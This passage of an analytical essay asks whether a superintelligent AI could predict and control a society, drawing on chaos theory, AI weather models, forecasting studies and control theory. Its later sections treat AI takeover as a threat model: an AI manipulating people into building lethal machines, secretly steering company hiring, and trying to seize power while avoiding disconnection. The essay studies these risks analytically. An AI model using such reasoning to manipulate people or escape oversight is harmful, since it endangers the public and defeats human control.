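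A panel of five AI models rated the flat teams' reports more useful, by 4.72 to 4.62 on a five-point scale, and slightly clearer. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Their first drafts were about as good as the flat teams' reports, but after the manager intervened, the final versions contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". The writers seem to have responded to criticism by writing more vaguely.

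This is a small difference on one kind of task, and the judges were the same five models that had written the reports. The two kinds of team were equally accurate on facts that a program could check, such as a laptop's memory, and both got nearly all of them right. Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority is useful when the manager can verify the work and harmful when the manager can only give an opinion. Their experiment supports the claim about harm better than the claim about usefulness, because the teams made too few checkable errors for a manager's authority to improve accuracy much.

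Coordinating is also difficult in itself. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) tested different models as the central agent and found that most could not keep delegating coherently over many steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored about 80% for the structure of its plans but completed only about 30% of the tasks. A superintelligence would presumably do far better.

Other experiments favour more organisation. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that a team with an explicit organisation outperformed four existing methods, some of them decentralised, on 25 simulated wildfire tasks. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) found that agents sometimes produced conflicting work when they chose their own coding tasks. A central agent can prevent this by letting only one agent change a shared file at a time.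 But if it also fixes each agent's tasks in advance, one slow agent can delay the others.

Mieczkowski and colleagues also tested how much time a team can save, whoever is in charge. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the greatest possible speed-up as

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the work that agents can do at the same time and s is the number of agents. Five agents can finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one if p is 0.9, but only 1.2 times as fast if p is 0.2. The teams mostly stayed below these limits. A central AI with a million helpers would face the same law when each step of a project depended on the one before.

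### From small teams to a civilisation

These experiments leave out most of what makes central decisions hard in a society. The agents had no private interests, so unlike Soviet factory managers, they gained nothing by hiding what they could do. In the laptop experiment, all five agents could read a shared record. The experiments therefore tested how to divide work more than how to collect dispersed knowledge. A test closer to real conditions would give each agent facts that the others could not see, reward it for its own results and change the situation while the team was working.

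A single agent's success on a small problem doesn't show that one could run an economy. A single agent can do well in Minecraft because everything it needs to know is in front of it. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents usually stopped helping once one agent could succeed about 45% of the time, which suggests that more capable AIs will need less help on problems of this size. But an agent running a whole economy would still depend for its information on what is in effect a very large team of people and machines elsewhere.

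Size is another difficulty. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents and found that the number of reasoning steps grew faster than the number of agents. They estimate a team of ten would need about 157 steps, compared with seven for a single agent. Nobody knows whether that pattern would continue in a team of a million. A large organisation would probably use layers of managers instead of having everyone talk to everyone. Each layer would reduce the number of messages but could lose details on the way up.

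No one structure suits every task, and this is the finding most likely to hold at a larger scale. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a program that chooses how LLM agents work together on each new task. In a controlled test, it picked the right method 82% of the time and did better than any of six fixed methods. A central AI could do the same for a whole society, running the power grid itself and leaving flour orders to bakers. It would still decide who makes each decision, even if it made relatively few itself.

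## How far ahead could a superintelligence predict?

Anyone making a decision needs some idea of its consequences. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment. If it could also analyse this information, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain" to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. An all-powerful AI would need to predict the future almost this well.

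*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that no machine bound by the laws of physics could predict everything, even with unlimited intelligence, memory and computing power. The paper leaves aside whether the universe is deterministic. Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future because it knew the present exactly, but a real machine can know the present only approximately. Instruments have limited precision, computers round their results, outside influences disturb whatever the machine is studying, and heat and quantum effects jostle its atoms. These small errors often don't matter, but in some systems they grow until they ruin the forecast.

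### The prediction horizon

A chaotic system is one in which small uncertainties about the present grow exponentially over time. If the initial error is E₀ and the error grows at a rate h, the error after a time t is

E(t) = E₀ × e^(ht),

where e is about 2.718. The forecast fails when the error reaches the largest one the forecaster can tolerate, E_max. Setting E(t) equal to E_max and solving for the time gives

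T = (1/h) × ln(E_max / E₀).

T is the prediction horizon if E_max is the typical difference between two randomly chosen states of the system. Beyond T, a forecast of the exact state is no better than the long-run average.

Because of the logarithm, long forecasts require extremely small initial errors. Suppose errors double every day and a forecast lasts ten days. Halving the initial error adds one day. A 20-day forecast needs an initial error about a thousand times smaller, and a 30-day forecast needs one about a million times smaller. A superintelligence could build better instruments and make fewer calculation errors, but it could not reduce h by thinking harder, because h is a property of the system.

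### A game of pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a simple case in which a ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table without losing speed. The disks stand in a triangle. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two of them is 5 cm.

Two shots that travel side by side, a tiny distance d apart, strike the curved disk at points where its surface faces in slightly different directions. These directions differ by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles the difference, so the two paths separate at an angle of at least 2d/R. When the shots reach the next disk, they are at least 2L/R × d apart, which is five times the original distance. After N bounces, the distance has grown by a factor of at least 5^N.

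A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would therefore lose track of the ball after about three bounces. One accurate to the width of an atom, a million times better, would track it for only about 8.6 more bounces (ln(1,000,000) / ln 5). Two shots that start an atom's width apart would be 2.4 cm apart by the twelfth bounce. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one shot could hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it.

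Heninger treats the width of an atom as the limit, in principle, on how precisely the ball's position can be measured. He cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which implies that the more precisely an object's position is fixed, the less precisely its velocity can be. But this effect is tiny for heavy objects, and gravitational-wave detectors already measure mirror movements far smaller than an atom. For an 80-gram ball travelling at a metre a second, the uncertainty principle alone would allow a prediction of about 22 bounces, so his figure of 12 is too low as an absolute limit. The correction still illustrates his main point, because the ten extra bounces require a measurement roughly 17 million times more precise. Good players avoid the problem by keeping the ball away from the disks, which requires control rather than long-range prediction.

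### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the standard example of chaos outside the laboratory. Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, but most estimates of the limit are longer. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit to Jule Charney and colleagues, who found in 1966 that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

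In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason for a limit on prediction. Errors about small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors about large ones, such as storm systems, and they spread from the small features to the large ones. The growth rate h therefore rises as the error shrinks, instead of staying constant. Suppose the first tenfold improvement in measurement adds five days to a forecast, the next adds two and a half, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. However many improvements follow, together they never add more than ten days. Better measurement always extends the pinball prediction a little, but in Lorenz's account forecasts cannot go beyond a certain date, however precise the measurements are. Some researchers call this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

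Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out important processes. Models that include them give somewhat longer limits. Vonich and Hakim cite experiments in which errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics. Averaging many runs of a model from slightly different starting points extends some forecasting skill to about 23 days.

### What machine learning has changed

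Neural networks trained on about 40 years of weather records now beat the best physics-based models on many standard measures. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the networks also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, which lets researchers do experiments that would once have taken too long.

Vonich and Hakim used Google DeepMind's GraphCast to search for better starting conditions for weather forecasts. They ran a forecast, compared it with what had happened, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. They did this for 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020. The error after ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, which they tuned over 32 days, useful skill lasted for 27.5 days and some skill was still detectable after 33 days.

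This is about twice the traditional limit, but nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the following weeks' weather. A forecaster could add the average of all the adjustments to the starting states without knowing the future, but this reduced errors by only 1–2%. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting states exist and leave open whether anyone can find them in time to use them.

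The adjusted states may not describe the atmosphere more accurately than the original ones. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to another AI model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, its four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of the adjustment had evidently cancelled out GraphCast's mistakes. The comparison slightly disadvantages Pangu-Weather, which could use only some of the adjusted information.

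In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then adjusted GraphCast and left the starting state alone. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so a better forecast does not show whether the error was in the description of the atmosphere or in the model. They also adjusted the starting state and GraphCast together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The gap between the two models' average improvements shrank from 64% to 10%. This method may lead to more accurate descriptions of the atmosphere, though it still relies on hindsight.

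### The missing butterfly effect

AI models could also seem to break the two-week limit because they leave out the process that causes it. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran an AI model several times from almost identical starting points. The differences grew slowly, whereas in standard models they grow quickly. In a larger test, Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that none of the AI models tested reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, the growth of small differences did not accelerate at all, and in others it accelerated only because of numerical noise.

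Chen and colleagues tested four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts instead of a single one. In all four, errors spread from small features to large ones as they should, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. All the runs began on the same day in June 2021 and lasted five days, so they are a narrow test.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute the missing butterfly effect in AI weather models to training data that leave out small, fast events. Pangu-Weather has versions that forecast in time steps of different lengths. The 24-hour version was skilful for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. In the one-hour version, small errors grew rapidly, much as in a physics-based model, but its forecasts were skilful for only two days. This comparison alone is not conclusive, because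 the one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, which gives its own mistakes more chances to build up.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a more convincing experiment on a simpler system, a set of equations by Lorenz in which eight slow variables, standing for large-scale weather, interact with 256 fast ones. An AI trained on complete data reproduced the rapid growth of small errors. But its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of an AI trained only on the slow variables, sampled at longer intervals. They conclude that the AI with less data had learned the average effect of the fast variables without the errors that come with tracking them. Seeing more would not have to make a superintelligence less accurate, since it could ignore what didn't help, but it might still forecast storms best by ignoring most of the clouds.

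Vonich and Hakim instead suspect that small errors affect the large scales only weakly. If such errors always ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks, they argue, no starting state should lead to an accurate forecast of real weather a month later. But a starting state tuned with hindsight can contain information about later weather that was not available when the forecast period began. The adjustable numbers amount to only about 1.6% of those in the 32-day record, which makes it harder to store the later weather in them. This is still possible, because weather at neighbouring places and times is so similar that the record contains far fewer independent facts than numbers. A successful month-long forecast made in advance would be much stronger evidence for their view.

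### When averages are enough

A system's exact state can be unpredictable even when its statistics, such as averages and the frequency of extremes, are easy to predict. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Leeds on 14 January 2040, for example, but that month will probably be colder than July.

In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models for two simulated years. FourCastNet began producing runaway values after about eight days, and Pangu-Weather eventually stopped reproducing the seasons. Aurora and SFNO kept a realistic seasonal cycle throughout. When the researchers gave Aurora January weather labelled as June, its output shifted to typical June conditions within days. Aurora also produced realistic weather from a picture of a cat. The picture contained no information about the atmosphere, so realistic-looking output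 is weak evidence that a model can forecast a particular day.

Forecasts of averages can still be useful weeks ahead. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes an AI that learned from more than 10,000 years of weather generated by another AI. It forecasts weeks or months ahead in a single step, with skill comparable to that of the European forecasting centre's system. Forecasts at this range usually give the odds of an unusually warm or wet period rather than each day's weather.

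Predicting totals would be enough for many decisions. An AI that set a carbon tax would need to know roughly how much less fuel people would burn, but not which drivers would cut back. Similarly, an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without predicting which ones.

Statistical forecasts can fail too. Heninger and Johnson point out that some chaotic systems can settle into several different patterns of behaviour, depending on how they start. A shallow lake may stay clear or turn murky, and an average of the two would describe neither. In other systems the odds change unpredictably, so past records may give a precise estimate of odds that no longer apply. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI weather models also have trouble forecasting extremes that have never happened before. A superintelligence might detect some of these changes earlier than people could, but it would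 have fewer past cases to learn from than it has for ordinary January weather.

### Is human behaviour chaotic?

Parts of the nervous system are chaotic under some conditions. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) describes experiments in which researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamander larvae and humans. At fewer than nine flashes a second, the retina responded to each flash in the same way. Above nine, the response repeated only every second flash, and above twelve only every fourth. Above fifteen, it became chaotic. Single neurons can also switch between regular and chaotic firing.

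Researchers disagree about whether the irregular electrical activity of a normal whole brain is chaos or noise. Activity during an epileptic seizure is clearly chaotic, and uncertainty about it doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes, partly from such evidence, that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate possible copy would match the original's behaviour for no more than a second.

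That conclusion is too strong, because a forecast fails only after its initial error has doubled many times. If an AI knew the state of a brain to one part in a million, the error would have to double about 20 times before the forecast failed, which would take 6 to 10 seconds at the rate measured in seizures. This is still very short, but a seizure is not normal brain activity, and most people want to predict what someone will do rather than the exact state of their brain. A baker who opens her shop at seven every morning will almost certainly open it tomorrow, whatever her individual neurons do in the meantime, because brains and habits correct many small disturbances. AI Impacts accepts that some behaviour is predictable long in advance, and nobody has shown that chaos sets the limit for the rest.

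AI Impacts makes a better case against very long chains of manipulation. It describes a story where an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation. This starts a series of events that no human could follow, which ends with factories building machines that kill everyone. Such a plan would fail if any link depended on something chaotic. This kind of uncertainty may help explain Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's claim that intelligence matters less for long-term goals. But an AI could still persuade people without simulating them in detail. An advertiser can make money without knowing which customers will respond, as long as enough of them do.

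Chaos also appears in larger groups, for example in some traffic patterns. But nobody has measured a growth rate h for politics or history as a whole, so the formula cannot give a prediction horizon for a war or an election. The accuracy of past predictions by people and machines is a better guide.

### Predicting lives

The largest test of how well researchers can predict individual lives was the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. It used an American study that had followed thousands of children from birth. The organisers gave 160 teams almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, collected up to about age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could see the true outcomes for half the families, and the organisers withheld others to test the predictions.

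Even the best predictions explained only about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about 5% of the variation in the other four outcomes. Guessing the average for everyone would score 0%. Complicated machine-learning models did little better than a simple one that used four pieces of information.

These results come from the methods of their time and a fairly small group of families. Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed, and published their conclusions in 2024. They distinguished between errors caused by missing information and errors caused by having too few examples to learn from. A superintelligence with records of a billion lives could greatly reduce the second kind. It could also collect information that no survey had asked for, such as messages between friends.

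Some of the missing information did not exist when the teams made their predictions. If a parent lost a job when the child was twelve, no survey at age nine could have recorded it. A better model might have detected that the employer was in trouble, but whether the employer closed could have depended on a fire or a change of government. The uncertainty includes everything that might happen to the family in six years and how its members would react. Across a city, many of these chance events average out, so an AI might predict the number of evictions quite well without knowing which families would lose their homes.

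### AI forecasters and world events

AI has improved quickly at forecasting public events. The website Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, a tournament in which people and AI systems estimate the probabilities of events over the following months. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025, and an AI system won the Cup in 2026. AI systems can therefore now match good human forecasters, at least on questions of this kind.

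Winning a forecasting tournament shows that an AI did better than its competitors, but not how close it came to perfect prediction. Tournaments often use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and perfect foresight would score 0. A forecaster who always gave the right answer a 72% chance would score about 0.08, and one who always answered 50% would score 0.25. On ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of human and AI forecasters, superforecasters scored 0.081 in October 2025 and the best language model scored 0.101.

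The best possible score also depends on the questions. If every question were about a fair coin toss that nobody could observe, even a superintelligence could do no better than 0.25. For real events, nobody knows how much of the remaining error comes from poor reasoning, how much from facts that someone could have discovered, and how much from chance. If AI systems' scores kept improving, that would suggest the limit was still some way off, while a long plateau despite better models and more information would suggest they were approaching it.

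Most of the evidence also comes from forecasts that look only a few months ahead. Researchers can test an AI on older events, but it may have read about the outcomes during training, and a forecast made today about 2046 can't be scored for twenty years. A planning AI could rely mainly on short-term forecasts and keep updating them, but an all-powerful AI would have to predict accurately decades ahead, where there is the least evidence that it could.

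### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike the weather, people can react to a forecast. If an AI announces that a bridge will be crowded, some drivers will take another route and the bridge may be quiet. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such reactions don't rule out reliably correct public forecasts of human behaviour.

Suppose 10,000 cars would cross the bridge if there were no forecast, and every four cars in the forecast persuade one driver to stay away. If the AI forecasts p cars, the number that actually cross is

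10,000 − p/4.

The AI has to find a number that stays correct after people react to it. If it announces that 10,000 cars will cross, only 7,500 do. But if it announces 8,000, then 2,000 drivers stay away and 8,000 cross.

Some forecast will still be correct after it is announced whenever the outcome has fixed limits and changes smoothly with the forecast. If the forecast is zero cars, at least that many will cross, and if it is the largest possible number, no more than that can cross. As the announced number rises from zero to the maximum, it must therefore at some point equal the number of cars that actually cross. Grunberg and Modigliani used a more general version of this argument, which also covers forecasts of several things at once.

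When people react suddenly to a forecast, there can be no forecast that comes true. Suppose 10,000 drivers see a forecast of how many cars will cross a bridge, and each stays at home if it is above 5,000 and crosses otherwise. A forecast of 5,000 or less brings all 10,000 cars, and a higher one brings none, so every forecast is wrong. Real drivers have different thresholds, which usually makes their combined reaction more gradual. If they all took advice from the same AI, they might react together, and a correct forecast could be harder to find or might not exist.

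Even when a correct forecast exists, the AI has to know how people will react to it to find it. That is especially hard in financial markets, where traders who discover a pattern act on it until it disappears. Keeping the forecast secret avoids the problem only as long as the AI's actions don't reveal it. If the AI suddenly sends extra flour to one city, for example, the bakers there can guess what it expects.

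There can also be more than one correct forecast. If a trusted AI announces that a bank will collapse, customers may rush to withdraw their money and cause the collapse. If it announces that the bank is safe, they may leave their money there, and the bank survives. Either forecast would come true, so the AI would decide whether the bank survives by choosing which one to announce.

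## Can an AI control what it cannot predict?

An AI that cannot foresee an event may still be able to bring it about. For example, it could not forecast ten years of two strangers' lives, but it might get them to meet on a chosen street at the end of them. It could keep track of where they lived, then invite both to a job interview on that street, and send a taxi if one of them missed her train.

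In closed-loop control, or feedback, a controller measures the results of its actions and corrects as it goes. In open-loop control, it follows a plan fixed in advance. Chaos ruins a long open-loop plan because the errors keep growing. With feedback, the controller only has to predict as far ahead as its next correction, which may be well within the prediction horizon.

### What the pinball argument leaves out

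Heninger used his pinball calculation to argue that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot have a consistently successful strategy. Critics replied that the calculation describes a ball that nobody touches. Skilled players catch the ball and aim it again. According to one critic, the best can keep a game going for days and stop mainly because they get tired.

With one picture from a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, a machine can predict the path of Heninger's ball for only about three bounces. But the machine could use the same camera to take a new picture before every bounce and nudge the ball back into line. If errors grow fivefold each time and the nudges are exact, the ball is never more than half a millimetre off course and can keep bouncing between the disks indefinitely.

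A player who badly needed to win could also change the game by adding flippers, dragging the ball with a magnet or rewiring the scoreboard. Chaos makes a goal unreachable only if it blocks every way of reaching it. A government that cannot predict or divert hurricanes, for example, can stop subsidising insurance for houses on the coast, so that fewer people live in their path.

Critics also think the argument from chaos would wrongly imply that humans can control very little. Humans face the same chaos in weather and brains, yet they have built dams and travelled to the Moon. Nobody has shown that people have already found most of the regularities worth finding, which would be necessary to show that a superintelligence could do little more than humans.

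The critics are right that an unpredictable system can still be controllable, but this doesn't show that an AI could control any system it chose. Whether an AI could control a particular system depends on what it can measure, how quickly it can respond and what actions it can take.

### A plan with twenty steps

A simple calculation shows how much feedback can help. Imagine a plan with 20 steps, each of which has a 90% chance of success, independently of the others. If a single failure ruins the plan, the chance that it works is

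0.9^20 ≈ 12%.

Now let the AI check each step and try once more if it fails, again with a 90% chance of success. A step then fails only if both attempts do, which happens 1% of the time, and the chance that the whole plan works is

0.99^20 ≈ 82%.

This takes only about two extra attempts on average, and the AI has not become any better at predicting.

The improvement depends on the AI noticing its failures and on the second attempt being independent of the first. If the AI notices only half of its failures, the chance of success falls to 32%. It also falls to 32% if the AI notices every failure and half of them come from a mistaken belief that would ruin the second attempt too.

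In a story from AI Impacts, a confined AI causes a catastrophe by changing somebody's tone of voice. Its plan is open-loop, because it cannot see what happens next or try again. An AI with internet access could check its progress and correct whatever went wrong, so it would be much more dangerous even if it were no better at prediction.

### Controlling chaos with small corrections

Feedback also works in some strictly chaotic systems, and the corrections can be tiny. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) starts from the fact that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating cycles. A system exactly on one of these cycles would repeat it forever, but the slightest disturbance drives it away.

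In their method, the controller's designer first uses recordings of the system to find some of these cycles and picks one that gives good results. The designer also measures how slightly changing one adjustable setting shifts the cycle. The controller then waits until the system comes close to the cycle by chance. From then on, it changes the setting a little each time round, so that the system's own motion carries it back towards the cycle. The method doesn't require knowing the equations that govern the system.

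A simple model of a fish population shows how the corrections work. If x is the population as a fraction of the largest possible one, and r describes how fast the fish breed, the population in the next generation is

x(next) = r × x × (1 − x).

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, simulated this equation with r = 3.7825, which makes the population fluctuate chaotically. A population of exactly 0.736 would stay constant, but a small error around that value grows about 1.8-fold each generation and changes sign, so too many fish in one generation mean too few in the next. From generation 50, a controller changed r whenever the population was between 0.725 and 0.745. If the population was too high by e, the controller raised r by 7e, which cancelled most of the coming fall and made the next error only about 0.4 times as large as the last. The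 controller never had to change r by more than about 2%. When Touchette and Lloyd switched it off at generation 150, the chaos returned immediately.

A controller limited to small corrections has to wait until the system comes close enough to the desired cycle. Ott and colleagues tested their method on the Hénon map, a standard chaotic system with two variables. Their formula implies that making the largest allowed correction ten times smaller makes the average wait about 15 times longer. Random noise can also knock the system away from the cycle, and then the controller has to wait again. Waiting may not matter in a laboratory, but a government trying to end a war could not wait for events to move towards peace by chance.

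Chaos can even help the controller, because a small adjustment can switch a chaotic system between very different cycles, while it would only slightly change a system that repeats one stable cycle. Within months, experimenters had used the method to switch a real physical system between two cycles at will. But the controller can only choose from cycles the system already contains. For example, changing r by 2% could not hold the fish population at 0.9. These demonstrations also involved systems with very few variables, and nobody has controlled the weather or an economy in this way.

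### Enough different responses

In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), described one general requirement for control. His law of requisite variety says that a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the different disturbances it faces. In its simplest form,

number of possible results ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

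If a bakery chain's headquarters faces 12 kinds of problem and can choose from only three instructions, at least four different results will occur. To get the same good result every time, it needs at least 12 instructions.

The law assumes that if the controller always gives the same response, different disturbances lead to different results, but often they don't. One response can deal with many disturbances, as a roof keeps out rain, snow and hail. Having enough responses also doesn't guarantee control, because the controller has to know which one to use.

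A central AI could easily have enough different responses for the problems it faces. If each of a thousand bakeries has one of 12 problems every morning, there are 12^1000 possible combinations. To deal with them all, the AI would have to send each bakery its own instruction instead of sending every bakery the same one, but the whole set would take up less than half a kilobyte. Finding out which problem each bakery has would be harder.

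### What one bit of information is worth

Information theory gives a way to measure how much a controller has to find out. It measures uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p × log₂(p),

where p is the probability of each possible state and the sum covers all of them. A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of one bit, and a system with eight equally likely states has three bits. If the controller knows the state for certain, the entropy is zero.

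In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how far feedback can reduce entropy:

reduction with feedback ≤ best reduction without feedback + information gathered.

Each bit of information therefore allows at most one extra bit of reduction. Their later paper specifies that the "best reduction without feedback" has to be the best for any starting probabilities, because a measurement changes the probabilities the controller works with.

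Someone who can flip a lamp's switch but cannot see the lamp cannot reduce the uncertainty about whether it is on. One look provides one bit of information, which is exactly enough to make sure the lamp ends up off. A sensor that is wrong 10% of the time provides only about 0.53 bits, and someone relying on it will still leave the lamp on 10% of the time.

A person who can cut the power to the building can make sure the lamp is off without looking at it. Blunt actions like this, which lead to the same result from many starting points, can replace information. Some actions also stabilize a system without any measurement. A rod balanced upright on a pivot normally falls over, but it will stay up if a motor shakes the pivot up and down fast enough.

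The limit applies to both linear and nonlinear systems, as long as the set of available actions is fixed. It covers a single round of measurement and action, and Touchette and Lloyd needed a modified version for continuous control. It is only an upper limit, so a controller can still waste information by measuring the wrong thing. Low entropy also doesn't mean that the result is good, since there is very little uncertainty about an economy if every factory is certain to have closed.

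In a chaotic system, uncertainty grows by itself. If errors grow fivefold per step whatever action the controller takes, then without feedback its uncertainty increases by log₂(5), or about 2.3, bits per step. To keep its uncertainty from growing, the controller must gather at least that much information per step.

### How fast the information has to arrive

The data-rate theorem gives the same figure by a different route and shows when a measurement supplies enough information. If a machine has located the pinball to within a band one millimetre wide, the band grows to five millimetres by the next bounce. A measurement of R bits divides the band into 2^R equal parts and shows which part contains the ball. Two bits narrow the band to 1.25 millimetres, which is still wider than it was a bounce earlier, while three bits narrow it to about 0.6 millimetres. The uncertainty shrinks only if 2^R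 is greater than 5, so the machine needs more than 2.3 bits per bounce on average.

More generally, if errors grow by a factor λ at each step, the controller needs

R > log₂(λ) bits per step.

Real systems also suffer new disturbances. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, study systems of the form

x(next) = λx + u + w,

where x is the error, u is the controller's correction and w is a disturbance of limited size. In one example, errors grow by half at each step, disturbances are never larger than 0.5, and the controller learns only whether x is above zero. By pushing 1.5 units in the opposite direction each time, it keeps x between −2 and 2 forever. A single bit per step is enough because log₂(1.5) is only about 0.6.

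Meeting the minimum stops the error from running away but doesn't make it small. If disturbances can fall anywhere in a band of width W, the narrowest band in which the controller can be sure of keeping x has a width of

W / (1 − λ/2^R).

If each disturbance to the pinball falls within a one-millimetre band, a controller that receives three bits per bounce can keep the ball within a band about 2.7 millimetres wide. With four bits, the width falls to about 1.5 millimetres. More bits can never reduce it below one millimetre, because the latest disturbance always comes after the latest measurement.

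The basic theorem assumes that errors grow by the same known factor everywhere, that every message arrives intact and that the controller can make corrections of any size. It also assumes that disturbances follow no pattern the controller could use. Sahai and Mitter mention a case in which errors grow fourfold but the disturbance is always exactly 1 or −1, so the controller needs only one bit per step instead of two.

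Researchers have relaxed most of these assumptions. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) shows that a limited number of bits per step can stabilise a system even if its growth factor varies randomly and has no upper limit. *Data Rate Limitations for Stabilization of Uncertain Systems over Lossy Channels* (Okano and Ishii, 2012) considers a controller that has only an approximate model of the system. The data rate it needs depends on the size of the uncertainty. If the growth factor could be anything from four to six, for example, the controller needs at least the data rate that a factor of six requires.

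Missing measurements can be worse than imprecise ones. In *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009) analyse a link whose quality changes randomly. If errors grow by a factor of λ per step, the average squared error stays limited only if fewer than one in λ² measurements go missing, even if every measurement that arrives is perfect. With fivefold growth, that is one in 25, or 4%. Each missing measurement multiplies the squared error by 25, so a few long runs of them can dominate the average. If errors grew by only 20% per step, the controller could lose up to 69% of its measurements.

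Noise in the messages creates a further problem. Engineers usually make a noisy link reliable by spreading each message over a long block of signals, but the controller cannot wait for the whole block while the error grows. Sahai and Mitter show that the link's ordinary capacity, which assumes such delays are acceptable, is therefore not always a good guide to whether the link can support control.

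Nonlinear systems, in which errors grow at different rates in different places, are harder still. Nair, Evans and colleagues, in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, study the minimum data rate for smooth, noise-free systems whose state the controller can fully observe. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that it is a fundamentally different problem to keep a nonlinear system near one point, to keep it inside a region, or to bring it under control from anywhere. The simple formula still gives the minimum rate for staying near an equilibrium. An AI might therefore know how much information it needs to keep inflation near 2%, but have no such figure for rescuing an economy from hyperinflation.

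### Delay, strength and irreversible mistakes

Even good information is useless if the correction comes too late. In the pinball example, an error of a tenth of a millimetre grows fivefold with each bounce. If the machine's nudge came three bounces after the camera took its picture, the error would be 12.5 millimetres. After four bounces it would be 62.5 millimetres, about three times the radius of a disk.

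Prediction can make up for some of the delay. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, adapted the method of Ott and colleagues to systems that move at least as fast as the controller can respond. Their controller calculates each correction at least one cycle before applying it. This works as long as the delay is well within the prediction horizon. Fast control needs less prediction, so experimental fusion reactors can hold turbulent plasma in place by constantly adjusting their magnets.

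The controller's actions also have to be strong enough. Suppose errors grow fivefold with each bounce, and the machine can move the ball by at most eight millimetres before the next one. An error of two millimetres would grow to ten, and the machine could bring it back to two. An error of three millimetres would grow to 15, and the machine could only reduce it to seven, so the error would keep growing. Similarly, a health service that can trace 500 people a day may be able to stop an outbreak in its first week but not in its fourth. An AI with limited means would have to notice problems early.

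Feedback also needs mistakes that the controller can survive. In the 20-step plan, 10% of first attempts fail. If a fifth of these failures are irreversible, 2% of steps will end the plan however often the AI is willing to try again, and its chance of success can't exceed

0.98^20 ≈ 67%.

An AI can often keep its mistakes small by first testing a drug on a few patients or a policy in one town, though this takes time. It may not be able to test an attempt to seize power this way, because a failed attempt would warn people, who might disconnect the AI or at least guard against the same method. A second attempt would then be less likely to work.

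### Opponents who resist

The data-rate theorem holds even when an opponent chooses the worst possible disturbances, as long as the disturbances stay within a known limit. But real opponents can exceed that limit, and they can also attack the controller's measurements and actions.

An opponent who makes corrections more often than an AI intervenes can undo each intervention before the next. If an AI secretly influenced a company's hiring once a month, but the managers reviewed their choices every week, its effect might never build up. This also weakens the idea that a superintelligence could use chaos to turn tiny nudges into enormous consequences. A small push can grow in a passive system, but people with their own goals tend to counteract it. But machines can usually react much faster than people, so people might need their own AI systems to keep up.

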